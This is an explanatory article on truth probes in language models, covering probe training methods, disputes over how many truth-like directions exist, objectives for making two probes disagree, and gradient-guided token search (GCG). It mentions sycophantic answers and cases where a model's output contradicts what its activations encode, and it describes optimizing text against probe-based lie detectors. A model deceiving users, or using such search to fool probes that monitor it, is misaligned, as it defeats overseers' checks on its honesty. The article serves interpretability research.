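# Optimizing Input Text to Make Two Truth Probes Disagree

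## Truth probes and why two of them can disagree

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers build such probes because a model can write a false sentence even when its activations distinguish that sentence from true ones. However, high accuracy on a test set does not establish which property a probe detects. Nearly every true statement in a simple test set ("The city of Paris is in France") is also one that most people believe, so a probe for common belief would pass the same test.

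Text on which the two probes give confident, opposite answers would distinguish them. Such text may be rare in existing collections, so one option is to generate it with an optimizer. The optimizer starts from a sentence, replaces its words step by step, and keeps the replacements that push the probes' answers further apart. A person can then judge whether the resulting statement is true, which gives evidence for the probe that agrees with the judgement and against the other.

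### From a sentence to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes a text of $n$ tokens as a sequence $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses the previous layer's output to compute a new vector, called an activation, for every token position. In models that generate text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. We write $h(t)$ for that vector in one chosen layer.

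A linear truth probe turns it into a single number:

$$s(t)=w\cdot h(t)+b$$

The vector $w$ is the truth direction, the dot product measures how far the activation extends along it, and $b$ is a constant offset. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". Two probes can have different scales, so their scores are standardized before comparison by subtracting each probe's average over a balanced set of ordinary statements and dividing by its standard deviation on that set. A standardized score of $+2$ is then two standard deviations above average in the "true" direction for either probe.

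Probe accuracy depends on the layer, and several works, including *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), report that it peaks in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues pick the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, this is layer 12, counting from zero. A control showed that their probes were not simply finding a direction in noise. All of them scored 1.0 on AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were replaced with random numbers.

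### Three ways to find a direction

Logistic regression starts from statements with known labels. It sets the probability of "true" to $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels most probable.

Difference of class means uses the same labels but no optimization. It averages the activations of the true statements to get $\mu^+$ and those of the false statements to get $\mu^-$, then sets $w=\mu^+-\mu^-$. The two methods can give noticeably different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* with a picture of hypothetical data, and a small numerical version of it shows how far apart the directions can be.

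Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth contributes $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ to the first coordinate, and an unrelated feature, perhaps the formality of the wording, adds the same amount $z$ to both, so that $h=(y+z,\;z)$. In the training data, $z$ is spread evenly between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ for both true and false statements. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so a difference-of-means probe uses the direction $(1,0)$ and gives the score $y+z$. Logistic regression, run to convergence on the same linearly separable data, finds the separator with the widest margin. Its direction is $(1,-1)$, which cancels $z$ and leaves the score $y$. For a true statement with $z=-3$, far outside the training range, the difference-of-means probe gives $-2$ and logistic regression gives $+1$. Accuracy on the training data would not reveal this disagreement, because both probes classify every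 training statement correctly.

Logistic regression happens to be right in this toy case, but its direction is not the one along which truth moves the activation. Marks and Tegmark tested probe directions in real models by adding each one to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's verdicts moved towards those it gives for true statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the verdicts moved all the way. For probes trained on statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, even though both classified the test statements (Spanish–English translations) about equally well.

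The training statements also shape the direction. Among affirmative statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. When they inserted "not", the correlation fell to $-0.63$, because "The city of Paris is not in France" still pairs two words that belong together. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements could therefore track how closely words are associated and still look like a truth probe. Training on both kinds of statement improved generalization. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a related problem, factual probes that overfit to a single topic such as geography, and pools three unrelated datasets to counter it. Weak models may have no direction common to affirmative and negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested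 them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does without labels in training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and form a contrast pair, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". Exactly one of the two is true. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" member and the average "No" activation from every "No" member, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the pair. A linear probe followed by $\sigma$ then assigns each member a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

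$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also makes it zero. The other term measures confidence, and is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. For the all-0.5 probe, it equals 0.25 per pair. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, because it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything, but the consistency term equals 1 per pair for that probe. Both terms are small only if the probe puts one member of the pair near 1 and the other near 0.

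Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. But the CCS loss is symmetric, so a probe that gets every pair backwards has the same loss as one that gets every pair right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation scored higher on the test set, and later work usually uses a few labels to choose the orientation.

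The loss also doesn't refer to truth. Any feature that takes opposite values on the two members of a pair will satisfy it, such as whether a named person agrees with the answer. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe this weakness in terms of salience, which is how much of the variation in the activations a feature explains. CCS removes the most salient difference within a pair, the answer word, and then relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge.

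### How many truth-like directions are there?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, conjectured that a language model represents only a few truth-like features, perhaps "what a human would say" and "what is actually so". If that is right, once a method has listed the candidates, a few bits of information, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, would be enough to identify the right one. Burns usually pictured one to three bits. He hoped to get them without human supervision, but a human label on a statement where two candidates disagree could also provide one.

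Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, challenged the conjecture by rerunning CCS on two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reaches at least 90% accuracy. He trained one CCS probe, then another whose direction had to be orthogonal to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, and less on UnifiedQA than on GPT-J. On UnifiedQA, one round lowered it from 92% to 91%. Linear combinations of these directions often work too. Including or excluding each of 20 directions gives $2^{20}$ possible combinations, a little over a million, and Roger concluded that singling out one of them takes at least 20 bits.

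Even untrained linear probes, with random weights and the sign chosen afterwards to fit the labels, averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The CCS probes were also not reliably consistent on new pairs. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of $0.04+0.16=0.2$, and the CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on held-out data. This was often because they classified both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false.

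Burns replied in the comments that 20 orthogonal directions are not necessarily 20 different features. Many planes can separate two clusters that are far apart in a thousand-dimensional space, and all of those planes may classify statements the same way. In a toy example from the same discussion, every true statement is at the point $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and every false one is at $(-1,-1,\dots,-1)$. Each coordinate is then a perfect probe, orthogonal to all the others, and no two probes disagree on any statement in the data. Burns saw support for his view in another of Roger's experiments, where accuracy dropped to about 50% after Roger removed the single direction given by the difference of class means. That looks like one feature with many readouts. Other commenters thought the result might be due more to linear algebra than to anything about language models.

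Accuracy on ordinary data cannot settle this dispute. In the toy case, the coordinates disagree only at points such as $(1,-1,\dots)$, so the relevant question is whether any text can move a real model's activations to a similar point. If readable text can, the two probes are functionally different. If a serious search repeatedly fails to find such text, Burns's reading becomes somewhat more plausible, though the search may just have been too weak.

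### When another feature wins

Roger's probes stayed accurate, but in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets on which probes lose accuracy because another feature is more salient than truth. They tested methods that use no labels, including CCS, and "easy-to-hard" methods, which train on an easy labelled task and rely on transfer to a harder one. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements of the form "x is larger than y".

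One dataset paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the methods, running on Llama 3.1 8B, had to pick the correct solution in each pair. The researchers then added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor had reached that solution's answer. The professor was right no more often than chance, so a method that tracked correctness should have lost no accuracy, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues attribute these differences to how salient each feature was, which fits the results, though they did not measure salience separately.

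The result was starker on natural data. LIAR is a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and in the version used here each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. When the prompt specified political stance, every method's predictions matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt specified factual correctness, most methods' predictions still matched the stance labels better. The results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. With a prompt about sexual explicitness, nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

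Canavan and colleagues also tested ensembles, each a weighted sum of 128 or 256 weak probes, in the hope that at least some of the probes would track the wanted concept. Some ensembles used random directions and others used principal components, the axes along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. The principal-component ensembles were the exception on LIAR, where they did not track political stance, but they still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments. No ensemble was reliable across all the tests. On the sycophancy data, rescaling the member probes to equal variance worsened the results, and normalizing clusters of activations separately, as Laurito and colleagues had proposed, did not appreciably improve them.

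A further test used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed mathematics with normative political claims, which have no agreed truth value. Good truth scores would vary widely on the mathematics and stay near zero on the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance that came from within the mathematics scores, which is 50% when the two sets of scores have identical distributions. None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%. A score far from zero therefore doesn't indicate that a statement can be true or false, and an optimizer that searches for extreme scores can easily select opinions instead of factual claims.

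In a LessWrong summary, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues say one of their hopes is to find candidate predictors on the hard data without labels, then use labels on easy data to select the truthful one. This is close to Burns's plan. They weight each probe by its AUROC on the easy set, steeply enough that a probe at 0.95 gets about seven times the weight of one at 0.75. But two probes that rank the easy statements equally well get equal weight, even if they disagree on other statements.

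### Probe A, probe B and the banana

In an idealized example with two linear probes on the same language model, probe A tracks truth and probe B tracks common belief. Both give "Paris is in France" a positive score and "Paris is in Poland" a negative one. They disagree on "Bananas are berries", because botanists count the banana as a berry, while most people, asked without warning, would probably say it is not one. Probe A might give this statement $+2$ and probe B $-2$. This is a confident disagreement, meaning that one standardized score is well above zero and the other is well below it on the same text.

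Real probes could easily have this relationship without anyone noticing. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". There is also some reason to expect a model to encode common belief rather than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" found in earlier probing work as consistency with the majority of training examples. In the paper's toy model, a subject's true attribute is likewise the one that appears with it most often. On that account, a probe trained on ordinary facts could be closer to B than to A.

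A model can represent both the correct answer and a systematically wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, Bob endorses a sum exactly when its first digit is one too high. Linear probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still predicted the correct answer on Bob's, even though the model's output was wrong, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For part of their analysis, Mallen and colleagues scored probes only on the examples where Alice's and Bob's labels differ. They could identify these examples in advance because they had written both sets of labels. For probes A and B, nobody knows in advance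 which inputs will produce disagreement, so the search has to find them.

We found no published experiment that runs such a search on two truth probes, but we only checked papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since June 2025, not older papers, forums or the rest of the web. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) is the closest work we found. It picks out subsets of existing question datasets on which pairs of language models disagree, but does not generate new text. Evidence on how well an optimizer can write the text itself comes from searches that target a single feature inside a model, a single probe, or the difference between two language models.

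## How to write disagreement as a quantity to maximize

An optimizer needs a single score for each text, but two truth probes produce two. The search therefore needs a function that combines them into one value, high when the probes disagree confidently and low otherwise. This function doesn't need the correct answer, because disagreement depends only on the probes' outputs. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which develops the same idea for image-recognition models, contrasts it with the search for adversarial examples, inputs that make a model err, where a correct label is needed to define an error. The paper also warns that an image that fools one model may fool the other in the same way. Pushing probe A towards a mistake is therefore not enough, since probe B's score may shift with it.

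### Putting both scores on one scale

The raw scores are $s_A(t)=w_A\cdot h(t)+c_A$ and $s_B(t)=w_B\cdot h(t)+c_B$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are offsets. Multiplying $w_A$ and $c_A$ by 100 makes probe A's scores 100 times larger but changes none of its verdicts. The training method sets this scale without reference to the other probe. A difference-of-means vector is as long as the distance between the class means. On perfectly separable data, logistic regression keeps lengthening its vector until regularization or a stopping rule limits its length. For linear CCS probes, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that only the length of the weight vector affects how confident the probe is. Maximizing $s_A-s_B$ would therefore mostly change the score of whichever probe had the longer vector.

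Standardizing the scores, as described earlier, avoids this:

$$a=\frac{s_A-m_A}{\tau_A},\qquad b=\frac{s_B-m_B}{\tau_B}$$

Here $m$ and $\tau$ are each probe's mean and standard deviation on the reference statements. Schouten and colleagues similarly calibrated probes to have equal variance in their predictions on a reference set when comparing probing methods.

When a probe separates the classes well, a standardized score near $+1$ is typical of a true statement, $+2$ is about twice as far from the midpoint, and $+10$ is far beyond anything in the reference set. If the probe gave every true statement one score and every false statement another, the standardized scores would be exactly $+1$ and $-1$. Some spread within each class moves the class means slightly towards zero.

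### Four objectives

The table compares four ways to reward text that probe A classifies as true and probe B classifies as false. Each column is for one possible pair of scores $(a,b)$.

| Objective | $(10,\,3)$ | $(10,\,-0.4)$ | $(2,\,-2)$ | $(-2,\,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a-b$ | 7 | 10.4 | 4 | −4 |
| $-ab$ | −30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $\min(a,-b)$ | −3 | 0.4 | 2 | −2 |
| $\log\sigma(a)+\log\sigma(-b)$ | −3.05 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −4.25 |

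Maximizing the difference $a-b$, the obvious choice, can fail to produce any disagreement. Scores of $(10,3)$ give a difference of 7, while $(2,-2)$ gives only 4, although both probes classify the first text as true. An optimizer can keep increasing the difference with text that both probes score as extremely true, provided A's score rises faster than B's.

The product $-ab$ is positive only when the signs differ, which removes that failure. But a large score on one side can make up for a negligible one on the other, so $(10,-0.4)$ and $(2,-2)$ both give 4. The opposite disagreement, $(-2,2)$, also gives 4, so the starting text influences which direction of disagreement the search finds. The gradient of the product is close to zero near $(0,0)$, so the search has almost no gradient to follow when a text is close to both thresholds.

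The value of $\min(a,-b)$ depends only on the smaller of the two terms. It is the easiest of the four objectives to interpret, because a value of 2 guarantees that $a$ is at least $2$ and $b$ is at most $-2$. Its disadvantage is that increasing the larger term has no effect. For example, the value at $(a,b)=(3,1)$ is $-1$, and it stays at $-1$ if an edit raises $a$ to 5 without changing $b$.

The last objective is a smooth alternative. If $\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(b)$ were the probabilities of two independent "true" answers, it would be the log probability that A answers "true" and B answers "false". Its derivative is $\sigma(-a)$ with respect to $a$ and $-\sigma(b)$ with respect to $b$. At $(10,3)$ these are about 0.00005 and $-0.95$, so nearly all of the gradient goes toward lowering $b$, which still has the wrong sign. The objective can still score a pair that agrees, such as $(10,0.1)$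 at $-0.74$, above one that disagrees, such as $(0.5,-0.5)$ at $-0.95$. But any value above $-\log 2\approx-0.69$ guarantees that $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, because a wrong sign on either one brings the total below that.

A typical true statement has $a\approx1$, and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73, so the smooth objective still rewards pushing scores well beyond the normal range. Multiplying both scores by about 4 before applying $\sigma$ makes the reward level off sooner, since $\sigma(4)=0.98$. A reasonable procedure is to optimize the smooth version, report $\min(a,-b)$ for the result, and repeat the search with the probes swapped. In practice the objective also includes a fluency penalty.

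### For linear probes, the difference is one direction

Despite its failure on $(10,3)$, the difference has a useful property. If both probes are linear and read the same activation vector, then

$$a-b=\left(\frac{w_A}{\tau_A}-\frac{w_B}{\tau_B}\right)\cdot h(t)+\text{constant}$$

The vector in brackets is itself a direction, so a method that finds text to maximize one feature can maximize $a-b$ without modification. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) present one such method in *ADAPT* and note that it accepts arbitrary directions, although they tested it only on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary of directions. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) addresses the same problem of finding natural-language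 prompts that activate chosen latents, with the goal of controlling a model's persona.

This direction can be almost pure formality, as the toy example of truth and formality shows. Truth was $y=\pm1$, formality was $z$, and the two probes gave $y+z$ and $y$. After standardization, $a-b$ is about $0.91z-0.09y$. Take two very formal statements with $z=5$. The true one has $a=5.4$ and $b=1$, so the probes agree. The false one has $a=3.6$ and $b=-1$, so they disagree. But $a-b$ is 4.4 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so maximizing it barely favors the statement on which the probes disagree.

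An identity shows what is missing:

$$\min(a,-b)=\tfrac12\big[(a-b)-|a+b|\big]$$

The sum $a+b$ is also linear in the activation, and measures how strongly the two probes agree that the text is true or false. It is 6.4 for the true statement and 2.6 for the false one, so their minimum scores are $-1$ and $+1$. A single-feature method therefore only needs an added penalty on $|a+b|$.

### Correlation matters, not angle

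It is tempting to judge how different two probes are by the angle between $w_A$ and $w_B$. But the angle treats every coordinate of activation space equally, while the scores depend only on those along which activations actually vary. The relevant quantity is the correlation of the two scores,

$$\rho=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of texts.

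The two measures can differ in either direction. In the earlier example where every true statement is at $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and every false one at $(-1,-1,\dots,-1)$, two coordinate probes are at right angles but have $\rho=1$. For the opposite case, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 100, with $w_A=(1,0)$ and $w_B=(1,0.1)$. The vectors are less than 6 degrees apart, but $\rho$ is only about 0.10 because the second coordinate adds a term with standard deviation 10 to probe B's score and nothing to probe A's.

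Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this matters for real truth probes. They call the formula the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, but the effective dimensionality of their data was below 100. They trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and measured its similarity to a probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended this to other models, layers and topics. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% in every condition, and the ordinary cosine as little as 6%. The Mahalanobis fit fell to 79% when the reference probe used the difference of class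 means. That weakens the link between $\rho$ and AUROC for such probes, but $\rho$ is still exactly the correlation of their scores.

The value of $\rho$ depends on the texts used to compute $\Sigma$. In experiments by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and fiction, generalized well to the other four. On sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each. So a probe for empirical facts and the all-domain probe should rank factual statements similarly but sycophantic answers quite differently. The researchers built the sycophancy dataset by adding invented user biographies to existing exam questions and keeping the cases where the model switched to the user's answer.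 Their results show that probes can agree on one kind of readable text and disagree on another, although they weren't searching for text that separates two probes.

### How rare is disagreement?

A toy model gives a first estimate. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. Stretch the cloud of points until it is round. Each probe's threshold is then a line through the centre, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, so

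$$\Pr(a\text{ and }b\text{ differ in sign})=\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

At $\rho=0.95$ the angle is about 18 degrees and the probability about 10%, but almost all the inputs on which the probes disagree are close to a threshold. For $a>1$ and $b<-1$, the difference $a-b$ must exceed 2. Its variance is $2-2\rho=0.1$, so its standard deviation is 0.32 and 2 is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean. The probability of exceeding 2 is about $1.3\times10^{-10}$. The full condition is stricter, with a probability of roughly $2.5\times10^{-12}$. At $\rho=0.5$ that probability is about 0.4%, so filtering ordinary text might be enough to find such inputs, but at 0.95 it would almost never find one.

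Real statements differ from this model in one obvious way. They form two clusters, one true and one false, instead of a single cloud centred on the threshold. For balanced classes, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use the standard decomposition

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{pool}}+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_{\text{pool}}$ is the average covariance within the classes. Much of the correlation between two good truth probes comes from the second term, simply because both can tell true statements from false ones.

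Suppose both probes have standardized class means of $\pm0.95$, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.31 within each class. The gap between the classes alone gives $\rho=0.90$, even if the two probes' scores are uncorrelated within each class. An overall $\rho$ of 0.95 then corresponds to a within-class correlation of only about 0.49. If scores are Gaussian within each class, a score has to fall about 3 standard deviations from its class mean to have the wrong sign, so the probes' signs differ on at most 0.24% of statements, rather than 10%. Confident disagreement occurs on fewer than one in a billion statements, because it requires one probe's score to fall more than 6 standard deviations from its class mean. For well-separated classes, the within-class correlation is therefore more informative about possible disagreement than the overall correlation.

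The other departure is in the tails. The same researchers found that scores within each class were mostly close to Gaussian, with skewness within $\pm0.5$ in 73% of cases and kurtosis within $\pm1$ in 79%. The sycophantic-lying data accounted for most of the heavy-tailed exceptions. An estimate 6 standard deviations out is extremely sensitive to heavy tails, so "one in a billion" holds under the Gaussian model but isn't a forecast for real text. It also doesn't limit an optimizer, which isn't drawing statements at random and may move activations well outside the range that $\Sigma$ describes.

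### Confident and marginal disagreements

If $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.1$, a small change of wording could reverse both signs, and a human label would reveal little about what either probe tracks. Most naturally occurring disagreements seem to involve uncertainty on at least one side, although the existing evidence comes from comparing a probe with the model's own output, not with another probe. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the final layer of two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared each probe's answers with the probabilities the model itself assigned to the possible answers.

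They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In "confabulation", the model's output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output are accurate on different subsets of questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong, though they explicitly made no claim about the model's intent. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Only CREAK, a set of crowdsourced true and false assertions, had a significant number.

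CREAK is a weak exception, though. GPT-J's own answers were right only 50.4% of the time there, about the rate of guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe. The outputs were also poorly calibrated, meaning the model's confidence in them didn't match how often they were right. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts could change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. Some of the apparent contradictions may have come from poor prompts.

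A search for disagreement between two probes should use a minimum margin chosen in advance, such as $\min(a,-b)\ge1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the scores from probes A and B. On well-separated data, this means probe A scores the text at least as high as a typical true statement and probe B scores it at least as low as a typical false one. Counting every difference in sign would fill the results with texts where at least one score is close to zero.

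### Token positions, layers and paired statements

The single-direction formula assumes that both probes read the same vector, but researchers read activations in different places. Cardoso and colleagues use the last token. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared probes trained on the last token, on all tokens separately and on the average over tokens, and chose the average. Averaging preserves linearity, so the formula still holds if both probes average over the same tokens. If probe A averages and probe B reads only the last token, the optimizer can raise A's score with wording early in the text and lower B's with the final token. The resulting disagreement would come from where the probes read, and might have nothing to do with truth.

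Reading only the last token is a problem even when both probes do it. Cardoso and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent that responds only to the token "foo". A search that can only append tokens would end up with "foo foo foo", because only the activation at the newest token counts. Ending every candidate with the same fixed words, or at least a fixed full stop, prevents the optimizer from choosing the token the probes read.

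If the probes read different layers, no single direction in either layer equals $a-b$, but one does exist in the vector formed by joining the two activations. The search is still possible because the gradient reaches the input text through both layers, but it needs software that accepts more than a direction in one layer. The simplest way to obtain $\rho$ is to calculate both scores on a set of texts and correlate them. Disagreement is harder to interpret across layers, because the later layer may have incorporated context that the earlier one had not. Schouten and colleagues found that the errors their probes made when context changed depended on the layer. A disagreement between a layer-12 probe and a layer-20 probe could therefore reflect different stages of processing instead of two concepts. Using the same layer for both probes avoids this confound.

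CCS probes are harder to accommodate because they evaluate a pair. In one of Schouten and colleagues' templates, a proposed answer appears once with the ending "is correct" and once with "is incorrect". They calculate the probability that the answer is true as

$$p=\tfrac12\left(1-p^-+p^+\right)$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two versions. A search must insert every candidate edit into both versions and run the model on each. It should also monitor the two outputs separately. If both equal 0.9, the formula gives 0.5, which looks like uncertainty but is actually a contradiction. An optimizer could also lower $p$ by changing the response to just one version. A penalty on $(p^++p^--1)^2$, the consistency term of the CCS loss, discourages both.

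### An experiment with two features

Cardoso and colleagues have tried a two-part objective on real text, although for two sparse-autoencoder latents instead of truth probes, and with the aim of activating both. In an extension of their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they maximized the $L_{0.1}$ norm of the two activations $f_i$ and $f_j$:

$$\left(|f_i|^{0.1}+|f_j|^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

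This strongly favours balance. Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, while 10 and 0 give 10, even though both pairs have the same sum. The norm serves the same purpose as $\min(a,-b)$, but it can't be applied directly to probe scores. Unlike latent activations, probe scores can be negative, and taking absolute values would make a score of $-3$ count the same as $+3$.

Three pairs worked. The first combined a latent for the Marvel films with a latent for words such as "bit" and "little". The second combined a latent for text about magnets with one for the token "syn". The third combined the Marvel and magnet latents. Its optimized prompt contained the phrase "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a Marvel character. The prompts were otherwise mostly gibberish.

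Other pairs of latents failed. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that two latents that each respond only to a narrow token sequence may be unable to activate strongly at the same position. Pairing a narrow latent with one that responds to a broad context worked better, since the final token could be chosen for the narrow latent and the surrounding words for the broad one. The brief experiment shows that balanced two-part objectives can work, but it gives no success rate.

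Two truth probes are probably a harder case than Marvel and magnets. The targets are $a$ and $-b$, so if the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.95, the targets have a correlation of $-0.95$. Most edits that raise one target will lower the other. The search has to find the few that don't, so the quality of its candidate edits is especially important.

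## Gradient-guided search over tokens

An optimizer can improve an image by computing the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes with each pixel value, and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the objective. Text can't be adjusted this way because there are no intermediate steps between one token, such as "lemon", and another, such as "banana". A gradient step can shift a token's embedding, but the new vector will almost never match the embedding of another token, so it can't be read as text.

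Trying every replacement isn't practical. A text of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 give about a million single-token swaps, and scoring each one exactly takes a forward pass (a run of the model on the changed text). Gradient-guided search instead uses the gradient to predict which swaps are promising, then runs forward passes on a small sample of them to measure their actual effect.

### Estimating every swap at once

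Let $J$ be the smooth two-probe objective from the previous section:

$$J(t)=\log\sigma(a)+\log\sigma(-b)$$

To differentiate $J$ with respect to the choice of token, the search represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token, gives the token's embedding. Looking the embedding up in a table would give the same result, but, as Cardoso and colleagues explain, only the multiplication has a derivative.

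A backward pass then applies the chain rule from $J$ back through the layers to the input. It gives a vector $g_i$ for each position $i$, the gradient of $J$ with respect to the embedding there. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ changes the embedding by $E_v-E_u$, so the predicted gain is

$$\Delta J\approx g_i\cdot(E_v-E_u)$$

Matrix multiplication evaluates this for every token at every position, so one forward and one backward pass produce all million estimates. A second probe on the same model adds almost no computation, because $J$ is a single number and one backward pass is still enough.

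### The algorithm

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023. With the two-probe objective in place, it runs as follows.

1. Start from a text of $n$ tokens, and mark any that the search may not change, such as a closing full stop.
2. Write each token as a one-hot vector, run the model as far as the layer the probes read, and compute $a$, $b$ and $J$.
3. Run a backward pass to get the derivative of $J$ with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. For token $v$ at position $i$ this is $g_i\cdot E_v$.
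4. At each position that may change, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest derivatives.
5. Make $B$ copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
6. Run the model on all $B$ copies and compute the exact value of $J$ for each.
7. Keep the copy with the highest $J$ and return to step 2. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when $\min(a,-b)$ reaches the margin chosen in advance.

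Step 4 can omit the old token's term, $g_i\cdot E_u$, because it is the same for every candidate at a given position and so doesn't affect their order.

GCG leaves most of the swaps it shortlists untested. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on texts of 10 tokens, with a shortlist of 512 swaps per position and 32 candidates per round. Each round therefore tests fewer than 1% of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps before choosing one, and a different random draw of candidates can easily lead to a different text.

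$J$ can also fall from one round to the next if the search chooses only among variants of the current text and excludes the current text itself. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) use this version in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* for Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which extends GCG by keeping several texts with different weights on fluency. GCG is the special case with one text and no weight on fluency. An occasional fall can help the search leave a poor region, but the program should then save the best text found so far.

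Finally, the search result counts as text only if the probes still disagree after its tokens are converted to characters and tokenized again. For example, the search might place "ban" next to "ana", two tokens that print as "banana". If someone types that word into the model, the tokenizer may produce a single token instead, with a different embedding and different probe scores.

### From HotFlip to GCG

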